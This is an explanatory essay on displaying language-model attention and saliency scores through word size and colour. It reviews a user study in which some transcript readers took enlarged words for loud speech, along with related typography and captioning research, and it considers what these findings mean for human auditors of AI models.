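# Showing a model's attention by enlarging words: how readers misread it, and what that means for human auditors

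## What does it mean to show a model's attention in the size of words?

A language model is a program that computes a prediction from text, such as the next word or the mood of a film review. To do this, it has to combine information from different words, which most current models do in a step called attention. This step produces a table of numbers, called attention weights, each of which measures how much the model draws on one word when it processes another. Some tools show these weights on the text itself. Size encoding prints words with higher weights larger, while a text heatmap gives them a darker or stronger colour, either in the word or behind it.

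Showing attention in the size of words is meant to let people see what a model relies on without reading tables. These people may be auditors, who examine a model to judge whether it is reliable, or non-expert overseers, who have to check an AI system without training in how models work inside. To use the display, both need to know what a large word stands for, which is not always obvious. Kim and Yacef (2021), in *An empirical user-study of text-based nonverbal annotation systems for human-human conversations*, tried varying word size in conversation transcripts with 104 students, and some thought the large words had been spoken loudly.

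### How a model arrives at an attention weight

A language model first splits text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), an interactive introduction for non-experts that runs the small language model GPT-2 in a web browser, starts with this step. In its example, "Data visualization empowers" becomes four tokens, because "empowers" is split into "em" and "powers". The model then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and revises the vectors layer by layer.

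Attention is the part of each layer in which information passes between tokens. The standard calculation comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The model computes three more vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it compares that token's query $q$ with the key $k_i$ of every token it may draw on. It does this with a dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Ferdi and Samu, in *A Deep Gaze into Attention Heads*, liken the query to a question, such as whether the word in front is an adjective, and the key to a possible answer. The analogy is useful, but nobody writes the questions, since queries and keys are numbers shaped by training.

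The dot products then become weights:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to one. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ first keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. If the numbers in $q$ and $k$ vary independently around zero with variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, so with vectors of length 64 a typical undivided score is around 8 in size. Softmax on scores that large gives nearly all the weight to one token, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this slows training by making the gradients extremely small.

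Take the phrase "the fluffy blue monster" and suppose, with invented numbers, that the query of "monster" gives scaled scores of 0 for "the", 1.61 for "fluffy", 0.92 for "blue" and 0.41 for "monster" itself. The exponentials are about 1, 5, 2.5 and 1.5, which add up to 10. The weights are therefore 0.10, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.15. The model multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds the four results:

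$$\text{output} = 0.10\,v_{\text{the}} + 0.50\,v_{\text{fluffy}} + 0.25\,v_{\text{blue}} + 0.15\,v_{\text{monster}}$$

This is a weighted average, and the everyday sense of "attention" adds nothing to it. Each weight is multiplied by a value vector, so if the vector for "fluffy" were close to zero, half the weight would go to a token that contributed almost nothing to the average.

### From thousands of weights to one per word

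The phrase went through a single attention head. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads side by side in each layer, each with its own learned way of making queries, keys and values. They stacked six layers in the encoder, the half of their model that processes the input, so the encoder alone has 48 heads. For a sentence of 20 tokens, each head has a 20 by 20 table of weights, which makes 19,200 weights in total, while printing the tokens in different sizes can show only 20 numbers, one per token.

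Designers differ in which attention weights they show and how they combine them. Ferdi and Samu let the user pick one head and one token, and show only that token's row of the head's attention table. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026), a study of how models that process both images and text perceive typography, averages over all the heads in the final layer of one such model. In *AttViz* (2020), Škrlj, Eržen and colleagues keep only the weight that each token gives to itself, and let the user choose the mean, maximum, minimum, standard deviation or entropy across the heads.

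Using the mean or the maximum across heads can change the relative sizes of words. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.9 in one head and 0.1 in the seven others, while a second token has 0.2 in all eight. Both have a mean of 0.2, so a display of means prints them at the same size. A display of maxima prints the first token larger, because its maximum is 0.9 and the second's is 0.2. Kim and Yacef point out that averaging over layers as well dilutes the signal and leaves out how the layers interact. When a word consists of two tokens, as "empowers" does, the tool must also combine their scores, for example by adding or averaging them, before it can give the word a size.

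One response is to leave the layers and heads unmerged. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) introduced a viewer that shows attention at several scales, because attention spread across many layers and heads is hard to decipher. The viewer suits a researcher with time to explore, but it doesn't produce a page that someone can simply read.

Some older models avoid the difficulty because they have one weight per word. *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (Yang et al., 2016) describes a network that processes each sentence in both directions, giving each word a vector that summarises the sentence around it. The network compares a transformed version of that vector with one learned vector that is the same for every text, which the paper describes as the fixed query "what is the informative word". Softmax turns the comparisons into weights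 within the sentence, and the weighted sum of the word vectors represents the sentence. The network then weights the sentences within the document in the same way.

Kim and Yacef trained a network of this type to predict emotions, with speaking turns as the upper level, so they had one attention weight for each word. That weight reflects more than the printed word. In "not good", for example, the vector at "good" also carries information about "not".

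### Scores that do not come from attention

The same displays can show numbers other than attention weights. A saliency score is any number that a method assigns to an input word to express how much the word mattered to the output. An attention weight can serve as a saliency score, but two other families of methods derive scores from the output.

Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if the input changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did this for images by taking the absolute value of the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel. A high value marks a pixel where a small change moves the class score a lot. For text, there is a derivative for each number in a token's vector, so the tool again has to merge several values into one.

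A gradient at a single point can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 entirely because of the input. The paper's remedy, integrated gradients, accumulates the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline (for text, vectors of zeros) to the real input. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the outputs at the real input and at the baseline.

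Shapley methods add the words one at a time and record how much each one shifts the output. The shift depends on the order, so they average over all orders. Suppose a sentiment model outputs 0 with no words, 0.8 for "good", −0.2 for "not" and −0.6 for "not good". Adding "good" raises the output by 0.8 if it comes first but lowers it by 0.4 if it comes after "not", so its score is the average, 0.2. The score of "not", calculated the same way, is −0.8, and the two scores sum to −0.6, the output for "not good". Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that among methods that split an output into a sum of such scores, only this one meets three conditions: the scores must add up to the output, an absent feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes as much or more. Calculating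 exact scores means running the model on every subset of the words, about a million for a twenty-word sentence, so practical versions approximate them.

Both approaches are still in use. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) builds on integrated gradients, and *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) builds on Shapley values. The two methods can give different results even on a trivial function. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the first number, while the Shapley calculation attributes half to each. They call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective". If word size showed these scores, integrated gradients would produce one large word and one small one, while the Shapley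 calculation would produce two words of equal size.

### Turning a score into type

Attention displays started out as heatmaps. According to Škrlj and colleagues, researchers in machine translation first used coloured grids to show which input words went with which output words, and later work on classification laid the colour over the document itself. Tag clouds on early-2000s websites had already made size familiar by showing more frequent keywords in larger type. A notebook on the code-sharing site Observable, *formas encoding a palabras con peso en un texto* (roughly, "ways of encoding words with weight in a text"), shows the same weights as circles, type size, lightness, horizontal bars or background, depending on one setting. Kim and Yacef both enlarged and darkened the words, hoping to spare readers some of the mental effort that heatmaps require.

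Colour can show whether a score is positive or negative, for instance with blue for positive and red for negative, but word size can show only how far the score is from zero. This is enough for attention weights, which are never negative. The −0.8 for "not", however, would have to appear as 0.8, and a reader would see that "not" mattered without seeing whether its effect was positive or negative.

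Then comes the scale. A common method stretches the scores of each text to fill a fixed range of sizes:

$$\text{size} = s_{\min} + (s_{\max}-s_{\min})\,\frac{w-w_{\min}}{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}$$

With type between 12 and 36 points, the four weights from the monster phrase give sizes of 36, 21, 15 and 12. If another head had almost even weights of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, the same formula would give 36, 24, 24 and 12. The table compares these sizes with those from a scale that runs from 0 to 1 for every text.

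| Word | Uneven weight | Stretched size | Fixed-scale size | Near-even weight | Stretched size | Fixed-scale size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.10 | 12 | 14.4 | 0.24 | 12 | 17.8 |
| fluffy | 0.50 | 36 | 24 | 0.26 | 36 | 18.2 |
| blue | 0.25 | 21 | 18 | 0.25 | 24 | 18 |
| monster | 0.15 | 15 | 15.6 | 0.25 | 24 | 18 |

"Fluffy" has five times the weight of "the" in the uneven case and about 8 per cent more in the near-even case. The stretched scale makes "fluffy" three times as tall as "the" in both, so a reader who sees only the page cannot tell whether the head gives "fluffy" much more weight or only slightly more.

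The fixed scale avoids this problem but makes differences hard to see in long texts, which is presumably why designers stretch. Weights sum to one, so in a text of 100 tokens the average weight is 0.01 and the average size is 12.24 points. A token with ten times the average weight would reach only 14.4. Stretching can also hide differences when one weight is much larger than the rest. With weights of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the stretched sizes are 36, 12.8, 12.3 and 12, so the last three words look the same although one has two and a half times the weight of another. This case is realistic. Škrlj and colleagues noticed that the first token stood out in most of their documents, possibly as a side effect of how the model was trained.

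Designers adjust the scale to deal with such problems. Yang and colleagues marked sentence weights in red and word weights in blue, and multiplied each word's weight by the square root of its sentence's weight. This emphasized important words in important sentences without making words in weak sentences vanish, as multiplying by the full sentence weight would have done. Suppose two words each have weight 0.5, one in a sentence with weight 0.04 and the other in a sentence with weight 0.64. Plain multiplication would make the second word 16 times as strong as the first, while the square root makes it 4 times as strong. The adjustment is reasonable, but people who haven't read the paper can't tell that it was made.

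### Two displays as a user meets them

In the tool by Ferdi and Samu, the user types a text of under 50 characters, picks a head and moves the pointer over a token. The other tokens grow or shrink with their attention weights, and the one with the highest weight turns red. The instructions read, "The larger the token, the more important it is". "Important" is a generous word here, since a token's size shows only its weight in a single head of a single layer, one of many in the model.

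*Sentiment Analysis*, a small online demo, uses an older kind of network to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It shades each token, with the legend "Darker = higher attention". According to its description, the shading shows which words the network "actually attended to when making the decision". This goes further than the legend by linking the attention weights to the decision, and whether they can be interpreted that way has long been disputed.

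Whether such a display works depends on four separate questions. The first is whether readers understand that size represents attention. Someone who sees "fluffy" at 36 points and imagines it shouted has misread the property, even if they judge the size accurately. The second is whether readers get the amount right. A reader may know that size means attention and still conclude from the near-even example that one word dominates. The third is faithfulness, or whether attention is evidence of how the model reached its output, which better typography cannot change. The fourth is whether people judge the model better with the display than without it, or whether it leads to over-reliance, where they accept wrong answers more readily because they came with an explanation.

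## What happened when transcript readers saw enlarged words?

Kim and Yacef came across the loudness misreading while looking for a cheap, automatic way to put tone, pauses and body language into written transcripts. They wanted a customer-service manager or a communication trainer to be able to review many conversations without watching them. Their experiment compared several transcript formats, one of which used word size to show a model's attention. The scores and ratings measure how well that format worked overall, but the evidence that some readers took size for loudness comes from their comments at the end of the survey. They published the study in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies* in 2023, and the numbers below come from the version they released in December 2021.

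### The transcript formats

In each question, participants read three consecutive turns of a conversation and judged whether the last speaker was angry, happy, sad or neutral. The conversations came from IEMOCAP, a collection of recordings in which ten actors, in man-woman pairs, play scripted and spontaneous scenes. At least three annotators had judged every turn, and the majority's label counted as the correct answer. One of the turns, "Alright um well that could be the problem cause", gives a reader few clues to the speaker's emotion.

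The three turns could appear as a video, a words-only verbatim transcript, or a transcript in one of three annotated formats (Jefferson, MONAH or MONAH+).

Jefferson transcripts are the established format in conversation analysis, the study of how people talk to each other. Gail Jefferson devised the conventions in the 1960s, and trained transcribers apply them by hand. A colon marks a stretched sound, a number in brackets gives the length of a silence in seconds, an arrow marks a jump in pitch, underlining shows emphasis, and capitals show loud speech. For example, "Ok::ay (0.2)" is a drawn-out "okay" followed by a fifth of a second of silence.

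All this detail makes the format hard to read. In *Glossary of transcript symbols with an introduction* (2004), Jefferson compares a colleague's plain transcript of a group therapy session with her own later one, which she calls "a nightmare". She defends the detail because it can change the analysis. In the plain version, the therapist mentions one patient's father and another patient asks about him. In her version, the therapist may have said "bothered", which the other patient heard as "father".

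MONAH ("Multi-Modal Narratives for Humans") uses ordinary words instead of symbols. The software measures facial movements, tone of voice and timing in video recordings, then inserts stock phrases such as "the doctor said angrily" or "the doctor leaned forward" into the transcript (Kim, Calvo and colleagues, *MONAH*, 2021). It follows fixed rules for when to insert each phrase. For example, a turn gets the word "quickly" if its speech rate is between one and two standard deviations above the average, and "very quickly" if it is two or more above. MONAH has no phrase for loudness, so its readers can't tell whether a speaker raised their voice.

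MONAH+ has the same text as MONAH, but some words are larger and darker. Kim and various co-authors had published this kind of display twice before without testing it on readers. Kim, Kim and Yacef made the first by hand in *Detecting depression in dyadic conversations with multimodal narratives and visualizations* (2020), using interviews from which a model estimated how depressed a person was. They showed a short extract from one interview and noted that the high-attention words were related in meaning to depression. Kim and colleagues then applied the display to practice consultations between medical students and actors playing patients. Both papers ended by calling for user studies.

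Kim and Yacef trained a hierarchical attention network to classify turns as happy, sad, neutral or angry. They normalised its attention weights and used the results to set the size and darkness of the words. In the *MONAH* paper, Kim and colleagues did this by calculating how many standard deviations each weight was above or below the average, then sorting the weights into four levels: below average, up to one standard deviation above it, one to two above, and two or more above.

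This can make a large lead and a small one look the same, as can stretching the scores to fill a range of sizes. With weights of 0.10, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.15 for "the fluffy blue monster", "fluffy" is 1.6 standard deviations above the phrase's average, which puts it in the second-highest step. With near-even weights of 0.24, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.25, it is 1.4 standard deviations above the average and falls in the same step.

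The network also assigns attention to the phrases that MONAH inserts. In the example that Kim and colleagues published, the display enlarged the annotations about leaning forward and a positive expression because they had high weights. Nobody in the consultation spoke those words, so their size could not stand for loudness. An attentive reader of MONAH+ might have noticed a similar clue.

### How the experiment worked

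Kim and Yacef recruited students from 27 universities in Australia, the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, and gave each a gift voucher worth 10 units of the local currency. They wanted half to be linguistics students, whom they expected to know the Jefferson system. They discarded 21 surplus responses so that both halves had the same mix of countries, which left 104 participants, 52 from linguistics and 52 from other subjects.

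The survey took 40 minutes. It opened with sample videos of each emotion and a clip alongside its four transcript versions. Participants also received a glossary of the Jefferson symbols. To continue, they had to identify the emotion in at least three of four further clips, and 78 per cent of those who tried passed. This screening kept out people who clicked at random, but it also selected people good at reading emotions from video, which may have raised the video score in the main experiment.

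The main part had 15 questions, three in each format. Kim and Yacef randomly assigned participants to five groups and rotated the formats between them. One group saw questions 1 to 3 as verbatim text, 4 to 6 in MONAH, 7 to 9 in MONAH+, 10 to 12 in Jefferson and 13 to 15 as video. The next group started with MONAH and finished with verbatim text, and so on. No participant saw the same question twice, but every question appeared in every format, so no format could do well just because it had easier questions. Each format received 312 answers, three from each participant.

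The rotation did not vary which format followed which. If participants answered the questions in numbered order, four of the five groups reached MONAH+ straight after MONAH, so they had just practised on the same kind of text. If that practice made any difference, it would have helped MONAH+.

Afterwards, participants rated the usability of the three annotated formats, judged how much each conveyed about pace, body movement and voice, and answered seven open questions.

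### Accuracy and usability

The usability scores come from the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Respondents rate how much they agree with each of ten statements, such as "I thought the system was easy to use".

| Format | Emotions identified correctly | Usability score |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 76.1% | not rated |
| MONAH | 67.3% | 68.1 |
| MONAH+ | 65.7% | 58.6 |
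| Jefferson | 65.2% | 41.6 |
| Verbatim | 61.7% | not rated |

Random guessing would get 25 per cent of answers right. Participants did significantly better with video than with any of the transcripts. They did not do significantly better with any annotated format than with the bare words, even though MONAH can describe a speaker as talking "angrily" or "happily". Training in linguistics made no clear difference either. With Jefferson transcripts, linguistics students got 69 per cent right and the others 61 per cent, a gap that could be due to chance. Kim and Yacef describe the linguistics students as faster, but their figures show those students taking longer, at 26.5 seconds per question against 24.6 for the others.

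MONAH+ came out 1.65 percentage points below MONAH, or about five answers out of 312. Kim and Yacef did not test this difference statistically. They did test each annotated format against the verbatim transcript, and those differences had a standard error of about 4 points, so a gap would have to reach about 8 points to be significant. The true effect of enlarging and darkening the words could be anywhere from about 9 points worse to about 6 points better. If it really were a 1.65-point drop, an experiment of this design would need more than 4,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting it.

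The analysis may also have been less precise than it could have been. Kim and Yacef treated the scores as if different people had used each format, but the same 104 people used all five. Comparing each person's MONAH+ score with their own MONAH score would have removed some of the variation caused by some people being better at judging emotions.

The usability ratings are more informative. MONAH+ scored 9.5 points lower than MONAH, and although Kim and Yacef did not test this gap either, they give standard deviations of 22.6 and 19.1. Treating the two sets of ratings as independent, the standard error of the gap is

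$$\sqrt{\frac{22.6^2 + 19.1^2}{104}} \approx 2.9$$

The gap is more than three times its standard error. If participants had found the two formats equally usable, a gap this large would occur by chance in only about one in a thousand such studies. Participants disliked something about the enlarged, darkened words, but the questionnaire can't show what. They might have marked the format down for being misleading, for picking out useless words or for being tiring to read.

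Plain MONAH did well by comparison. Even linguistics students found it much more usable than Jefferson, though Kim and Yacef had expected otherwise. In *Automated Conversational Analysis System*, Kim (2024) describes a later version, MONAHv3, as an improvement on manual transcription in accuracy, usability and cost.

### What the readers wrote

Two of the open questions were about the enlarged words. One asked participants what differences they saw between MONAH and MONAH+, and the other asked how they would improve MONAH+. Kim and Yacef quote about a dozen of the answers.

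Some participants misread what the enlarged words meant. One wrote that MONAH+ "visually relays more information about relative pitch and volume". Another thought that it used intonation, which helped the reader guess pace and emotion "more effectively". Both were sure that the display gave them information about the speaker's voice that a transcript leaves out, and they were pleased to have it. A survey that asked only whether people liked the display would have counted them as satisfied users.

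Others knew what size meant and still found it hard to read that way. One participant found MONAH+ harder to use "because I'm used to larger or bold words indicating tonal emphasis". Another complained that larger type "just made me emphasise words that weren't emphasised in the videos". The second comment suggests that size affected how the sentence sounded in the reader's head, whatever the reader believed size meant. A legend can correct a false belief about a display, but it may do less to prevent this effect.

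Other participants understood that a model had picked the words but thought it had picked badly. One saw no need "to be told what words the machine thinks are important", since the context makes that clear, and added that some of the choices didn't seem relevant. Another wrote that MONAH+ highlighted words "that were not helpful at all". Better typography would not answer these complaints. If the words had nothing to do with the emotion, either the network relied on the wrong words or its attention weights did not reflect what it relied on, which is a problem of faithfulness. It is difficult to tell which, because Kim and Yacef do not report how often the network itself classified the emotion correctly.

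The way the network calculates its weights may have contributed. The word weights in each speaking turn add up to one, so if a turn consists only of "yeah", that word has a weight of 1, while the top word in a turn of twenty words might have 0.3. A display that compared words across turns without correcting for this would print "yeah" largest.

Some of the praise came from people who seem to have understood the display. One participant thought MONAH+ was better at "highlighting the key words that it is using to make judgements". Another liked the bold text because it emphasised things they had or hadn't thought of when reading MONAH, and said it had changed their mind. It isn't known whether their new answers were better. Average accuracy did not rise, so the display may have led people to abandon right answers about as often as wrong ones.

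Some comments are hard to classify. The participant who praised the key words also praised MONAH+ for "showing emphasis", but emphasis can mean either a speaker's stress on a word or a designer's use of bold type. A researcher would have to ask the reader which one they meant.

Even for plain MONAH, which has no enlarged words to misinterpret, some participants suggested using capitals for loud words and italics for quiet ones, or showing loudness through font size. One suggestion for MONAH+ was to highlight the emphasised and louder words instead of the ones the algorithm chose.

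### Was it a bad design?

Kim and Yacef conclude that darkening and enlarging words to show attention "was a bad design". They cite the lower accuracy and usability of MONAH+. They add that the changing type disrupted the flow of reading and that some participants were used to associating large type with loud speech. The usability ratings are good evidence that these readers found this version of the display worse than no display, but the accuracy scores add almost nothing to the case against it.

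It is much less certain how much of the problem came from readers taking size for loudness. In their abstract, Kim and Yacef write as if enlarged words confused users in general, but in their results they refer to "a few participants". They did not count the misreadings, and even a count of the comments would have given only a minimum, because participants who took size for loudness had no particular reason to mention it. Participants wrote an average of 16 words about the difference between the two formats, and many used them to discuss something else.

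The survey collected data that could have helped show whether readers took the enlarged words for loud ones. For a set of conversation extracts, participants rated on a five-point scale whether each format gave enough information about "volume, pitch, quality of voice". Jefferson averaged 3.92 and MONAH 2.91. Participants also rated MONAH+, but Kim and Yacef leave those ratings out of their results. MONAH and MONAH+ contain the same words, and neither has any information about volume. A clearly higher rating for MONAH+ than for MONAH on voice, but not on body movement, would have been a strong sign that many participants read enlarged words as loud.

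We also can't tell whether size, darkness or the combination caused the trouble, because MONAH+ changed both together. Larger, darker words look bold, and several participants described them that way. Kim and Yacef suggest that future studies darken words without enlarging them. The layout may have differed as well, since one participant wrote that MONAH+ looked like a chat and another mentioned its speech bubbles.

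The report also doesn't make clear what participants were told about the enlarged words. Kim and Yacef mention a glossary for Jefferson but no explanation of the enlarged words, apart from the sample that participants saw at the start. Some participants wrote about what "the machine" or "the algorithm" considered important, so they had either received an explanation or worked it out. If everyone had read that size stood for attention and some still took it for volume, the habit of reading size as volume would be strong enough to persist despite an instruction. If they hadn't, the comments only show what people assume when a display has no legend, and one sentence on the screen might have prevented many of the mistakes.

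The Jefferson glossary may have encouraged the misreading. At the start, participants read in it that "upper case indicates syllables or words louder than surrounding speech". The same wording appears in *Jefferson Transcription Symbols*, a list from University Transcriptions, the firm that made the study's Jefferson transcripts. Participants then moved back and forth between formats. Having just learned that words in capitals are loud in one transcript, they could easily have assumed that words in large type are loud in another.

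Linguistics students rated MONAH+ 11.7 points below MONAH, and the other students rated it 7.4 points below. The gap between those drops is well within what chance would produce. One might expect a larger drop among linguistics students if the Jefferson system was responsible, since many of them would have known it already, but everyone in the sample had seen the glossary.

The task probably mattered too. Participants were judging emotions, and many said this was difficult without the video because they couldn't hear the speaker's tone, pitch and volume. So they were looking for signs of a raised voice when they came to a word in large, dark type. An auditor examining how a model processed a contract would not have that reason to think of loudness.

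Still, some of the association must have existed before the experiment. Hepburn writes in *Decoding Human Interaction* (2023) that Jefferson's conventions were meant to be intuitive and draw on familiar literary notation, including capitals for volume. Designers also use size to show volume. *SpeechCap* (2025), a captioning system for conversations in virtual reality, displays captions in three sizes, with the largest for the loudest speech.

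## Why does a larger word suggest loudness, and how well can its size be read?

Loudness is one of several things large type can mean. Comic-book letterers draw shouts in big, heavy capitals, but newspapers print headlines large because the news is important, and few readers hear those as shouts. A reader who takes an enlarged word to be loud is following the comic-book convention rather than the newspaper one, probably without noticing the choice.

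### Size, weight and the voice

Ordinary captions don't teach viewers that large means loud. *Typography and color* explains that style guides treat typography as a single setting for every caption. American viewers choose that setting in a menu on their television, so someone who picks yellow letters on black sees them for both a whisper and a scream.

Experimental captions vary the type, usually to show something about the voice, but their designers disagree about what size should represent. In *SpeechCap*, size follows the decibel level of the recording and colour follows the emotion. A11y Paradise's *Visualization of Speech Prosody and Emotion in Captions*, a summary of research with deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers, describes one style that shows loudness by letter thickness and another that uses size for arousal, meaning how worked up the speaker sounds. A second A11y Paradise summary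 covers CuCap, a 2025 system that lets viewers choose which feature of the voice controls size, weight or colour. Film captions have begun to vary their type too. TDC's *Caption with Intention*, an award page from a typography organisation, describes captions whose changing type conveys emotion, tone and pacing.

In *Hidden bawls, whispers, and yelps*, de Lacerda Pataca and Costa (2022) tested how much people can work out without a key when loud syllables are thicker, high-pitched ones sit above the line and slow ones have their letters spaced out. They chose thickness for loudness because people in an earlier experiment had preferred it to slant, letter width and vertical position. That experiment did not include size, although other designers had already used it for loudness.

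They showed 117 people short passages of Portuguese poetry in this type, each with two recordings of an actor reading the same words differently. Participants had to pick the recording that matched the type, without being told what the changes in the letters meant. They chose correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If they recognised the answer in some rounds and guessed in the rest, they recognised it in about three rounds out of ten. The recordings differed only subtly and the type carried three signals at once, so a plain contrast between loud and quiet might have been easier.

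Participants' comments varied, as that score would suggest. One realised that thicker letters meant louder sounds, and three worked out the whole code. Others found no logic in it, including one who felt that each round had its own pattern. Another wanted something closer to comic books. People do connect heavy type with a loud voice, but so loosely that many miss the connection even when they are looking for the voice and the type does show it.

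Ordinary print has a related convention, in which type marks the writer's own emphasis. Suppose a host expects Mark to bring Mary to a party, and he arrives with Ellen. Someone telling the story would stress "Ellen", and someone writing it down might italicize her name. Norton (2018), in *Typographic emphasis and contrastive focus*, uses this example to ask whether italics affect readers as stress affects listeners. The thesis opens with two quotations that show how easily people associate importance with loudness. Herman Melville's narrator finds that his handwriting "expands into placard capitals" because the whale is such a mighty subject. The comic character Alan Partridge repeats a word for effect and explains that the second one "should be said louder and slower".

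### What large type does to readers

A word's size can influence readers before they have any view about what the size means. In *Font Size Matters*, Bayer, Sommer and Schacht (2012) used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 25 people as they read 72 German nouns, split equally between positive, negative and neutral words. Each noun appeared at both 28 and 125 points. Emotional words produce a stronger negative electrical signal at the back of the head than neutral words, and researchers take this as a sign that the word has caught the reader's attention.

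The early signal differed between emotional and neutral nouns from 290 to 340 milliseconds after a small word appeared, and from 280 to 480 milliseconds after a large one. The effect lasted four times as long with large words, though it started only one 10-millisecond step of the analysis earlier. In a later signal, which probably reflects a fuller evaluation of the word, size did not change the effect of emotion. A transcript reader looking for anger might therefore give an enlarged "hate" disproportionate early attention. The experiment can't show whether this happens at realistic sizes, because participants read isolated words and the 125-point type was far bigger than any transcript would use.

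Misplaced emphasis seems to disturb readers less than Norton expected. Norton tracked people's eyes as they read short dialogues and stories in which a key word sometimes appeared in italics. In the second experiment, the italics sometimes fell on a word that contrasted with nothing. Listeners have more trouble following speech when the stress falls in the wrong place, so Norton expected readers to go back and reread, but found no sign that they did. The effects that did appear included longer looks at the key words and less skipping of them. Norton thinks it more likely that misplaced italics cause some difficulty that doesn't show up as rereading than that italics have no effect on meaning. If enlarged words work in a similar way, a reader could get through a display smoothly and still mistake its emphasis for the speaker's.

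The best evidence that size affects judgment, and that people can't simply choose to ignore it, comes from research on memory. Rhodes and Castel (2008), in *Memory Predictions Are Influenced by Perceptual Information*, showed 20 students a list of nouns, half in 18-point type and half in 48-point. After each noun, the students rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that they would recall it later. Their ratings averaged 49 for small words and 61 for large ones, but they recalled both equally well.

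When Rhodes and Castel asked another group how likely they were to *forget* each word, the large words got lower ratings than the small ones, 41 against 55. This suggests that the students were not just matching large words with large numbers. Students who had already taken one memory test still made the same mistake with a second list.

They then warned 54 students that the size of a word does not affect how well people remember it, and asked them to keep this in mind. The gap between large and small words shrank from 12 points to less than 4 but did not disappear. Afterwards, 17 of the students said that size had influenced their ratings. The other 37 said it hadn't, but they still rated large and small words about 3 points apart, compared with about 4 for the 17. A legend explaining that size stands only for attention may likewise weaken the effect of size without removing it, and asking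 readers whether size swayed them won't show who was affected.

Rhodes and Castel trace the bias to ease of reading. When they alternated capitals and small letters, as in "PiAnO", the words became awkward to read at any size, and people no longer expected to remember the large ones better. In a later study, they played words aloud at different volumes. Listeners expected to remember the loud words better, and again they were wrong. Size and volume push people's judgments in the same direction, which may partly explain why size seems a natural way to represent volume, although neither experiment shows anyone confusing the two.

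This carries over only partly to an attention display, because predicting one's own memory differs from judging what a speaker meant or what a model relied on. Blake and Castel (2018) note that the effect is strong just after a word appears and that a delay can remove it. It also seems to hold for single words, pairs and short sentences but not for longer ones. An auditor who reads a full page and thinks about it before deciding may be less susceptible than a student rating one word every few seconds.

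### When readers choose the wrong meaning

These findings and the comments from the transcript study both fit the hypothesis that readers misread a cue when the text has another property that the cue usually marks and they are looking for that property. Both conditions held for the students in that study, who were looking for signs of a raised voice that the text left out.

The hypothesis has to explain why enlarging important words sometimes works well. *Dynamik* (Nishida, Ishiguro and colleagues, 2025) describes a captioning system for people who watch videos in a foreign language. It keeps content words, such as nouns and verbs, at 18 points and shrinks the rest to 12. In "It might look like a sign of nuclear warfare", for example, "sign", "nuclear" and "warfare" stay large while "like", "a" and "of" shrink. Viewers can hear how loud the speech is, so they don't need to infer it from the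 size of the type.

Nishida and colleagues showed six short CNN clips to 84 people, 18 of them native English speakers. Each person saw two clips with ordinary subtitles, two with Dynamik and two with the small words left out. After each clip, they rated their understanding and effort, then took a quiz. The 30 people who had scored lowest on an English listening test felt they understood more with Dynamik, and with less effort. The other 54 showed no significant differences. Quiz scores did not differ significantly between Dynamik and ordinary subtitles in either group.

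Nishida and colleagues suggest that the quiz tested memory more than comprehension. This is plausible, since one participant made the same complaint. But Rhodes and Castel found the same pattern with single words, where large type made people feel more confident without improving their performance. On these results, Dynamik makes subtitles more comfortable to read, but whether it helps anyone understand them remains open.

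The hypothesis predicts that nobody in the study would take the large words for loud ones, and nobody is reported to have done so. This is weak support, because the mistake would have been hard to spot. English speakers usually stress the words that carry content and pass quickly over the others, so a viewer who took size for stress would have been right most of the time. Nishida and colleagues used this pattern of stress to decide which words to enlarge, and named the system after the musical term for changes in the intensity of sound. Some participants didn't notice what the sizes meant, although the instructions had told them. Some readers in the transcript study would therefore probably have missed even a clear explanation.

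Ren and Lyu (2025), in *Text Typography with Font Size Variations to Distinguish Information Importance*, gave 236 Chinese undergraduates written text with no voice, in which character size followed importance according to Chinese grammar. The larger characters drew the students' attention, and the varied sizes made the text more readable. With no speaker, there was no volume to look for, so this result also fits the hypothesis. However, better readability doesn't show what the students thought the sizes meant. A student who took them for the author's emphasis would have benefited just as much, since an author would probably have emphasised similar words.

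Another, simpler explanation for both successes is that people may accept enlarged words as important when the words are well chosen and look for another meaning when they are not. Grammar is a fairly good guide to which words matter, while several readers of the transcripts complained that the model had enlarged irrelevant ones. Even Dynamik drew some complaints of this kind, and one participant said that the important words "differ depending on each person".

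Captions for deaf viewers could separate the two explanations. A11y Paradise's *Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Perspectives on Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition for Captioning* summarises a pilot in which 21 viewers compared 12 ways, including font size, to show the software's confidence in each word it recognised. Speech has a volume that these viewers may not be able to hear, so the hypothesis predicts that many will take a large word for a loud one even if the confidence scores are excellent. If what matters is how well the enlarged words are chosen, accurate scores should prevent the mistake. Asking such viewers what they think size means would test the hypothesis much harder than either of the reading aids.

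### What this predicts for chat logs

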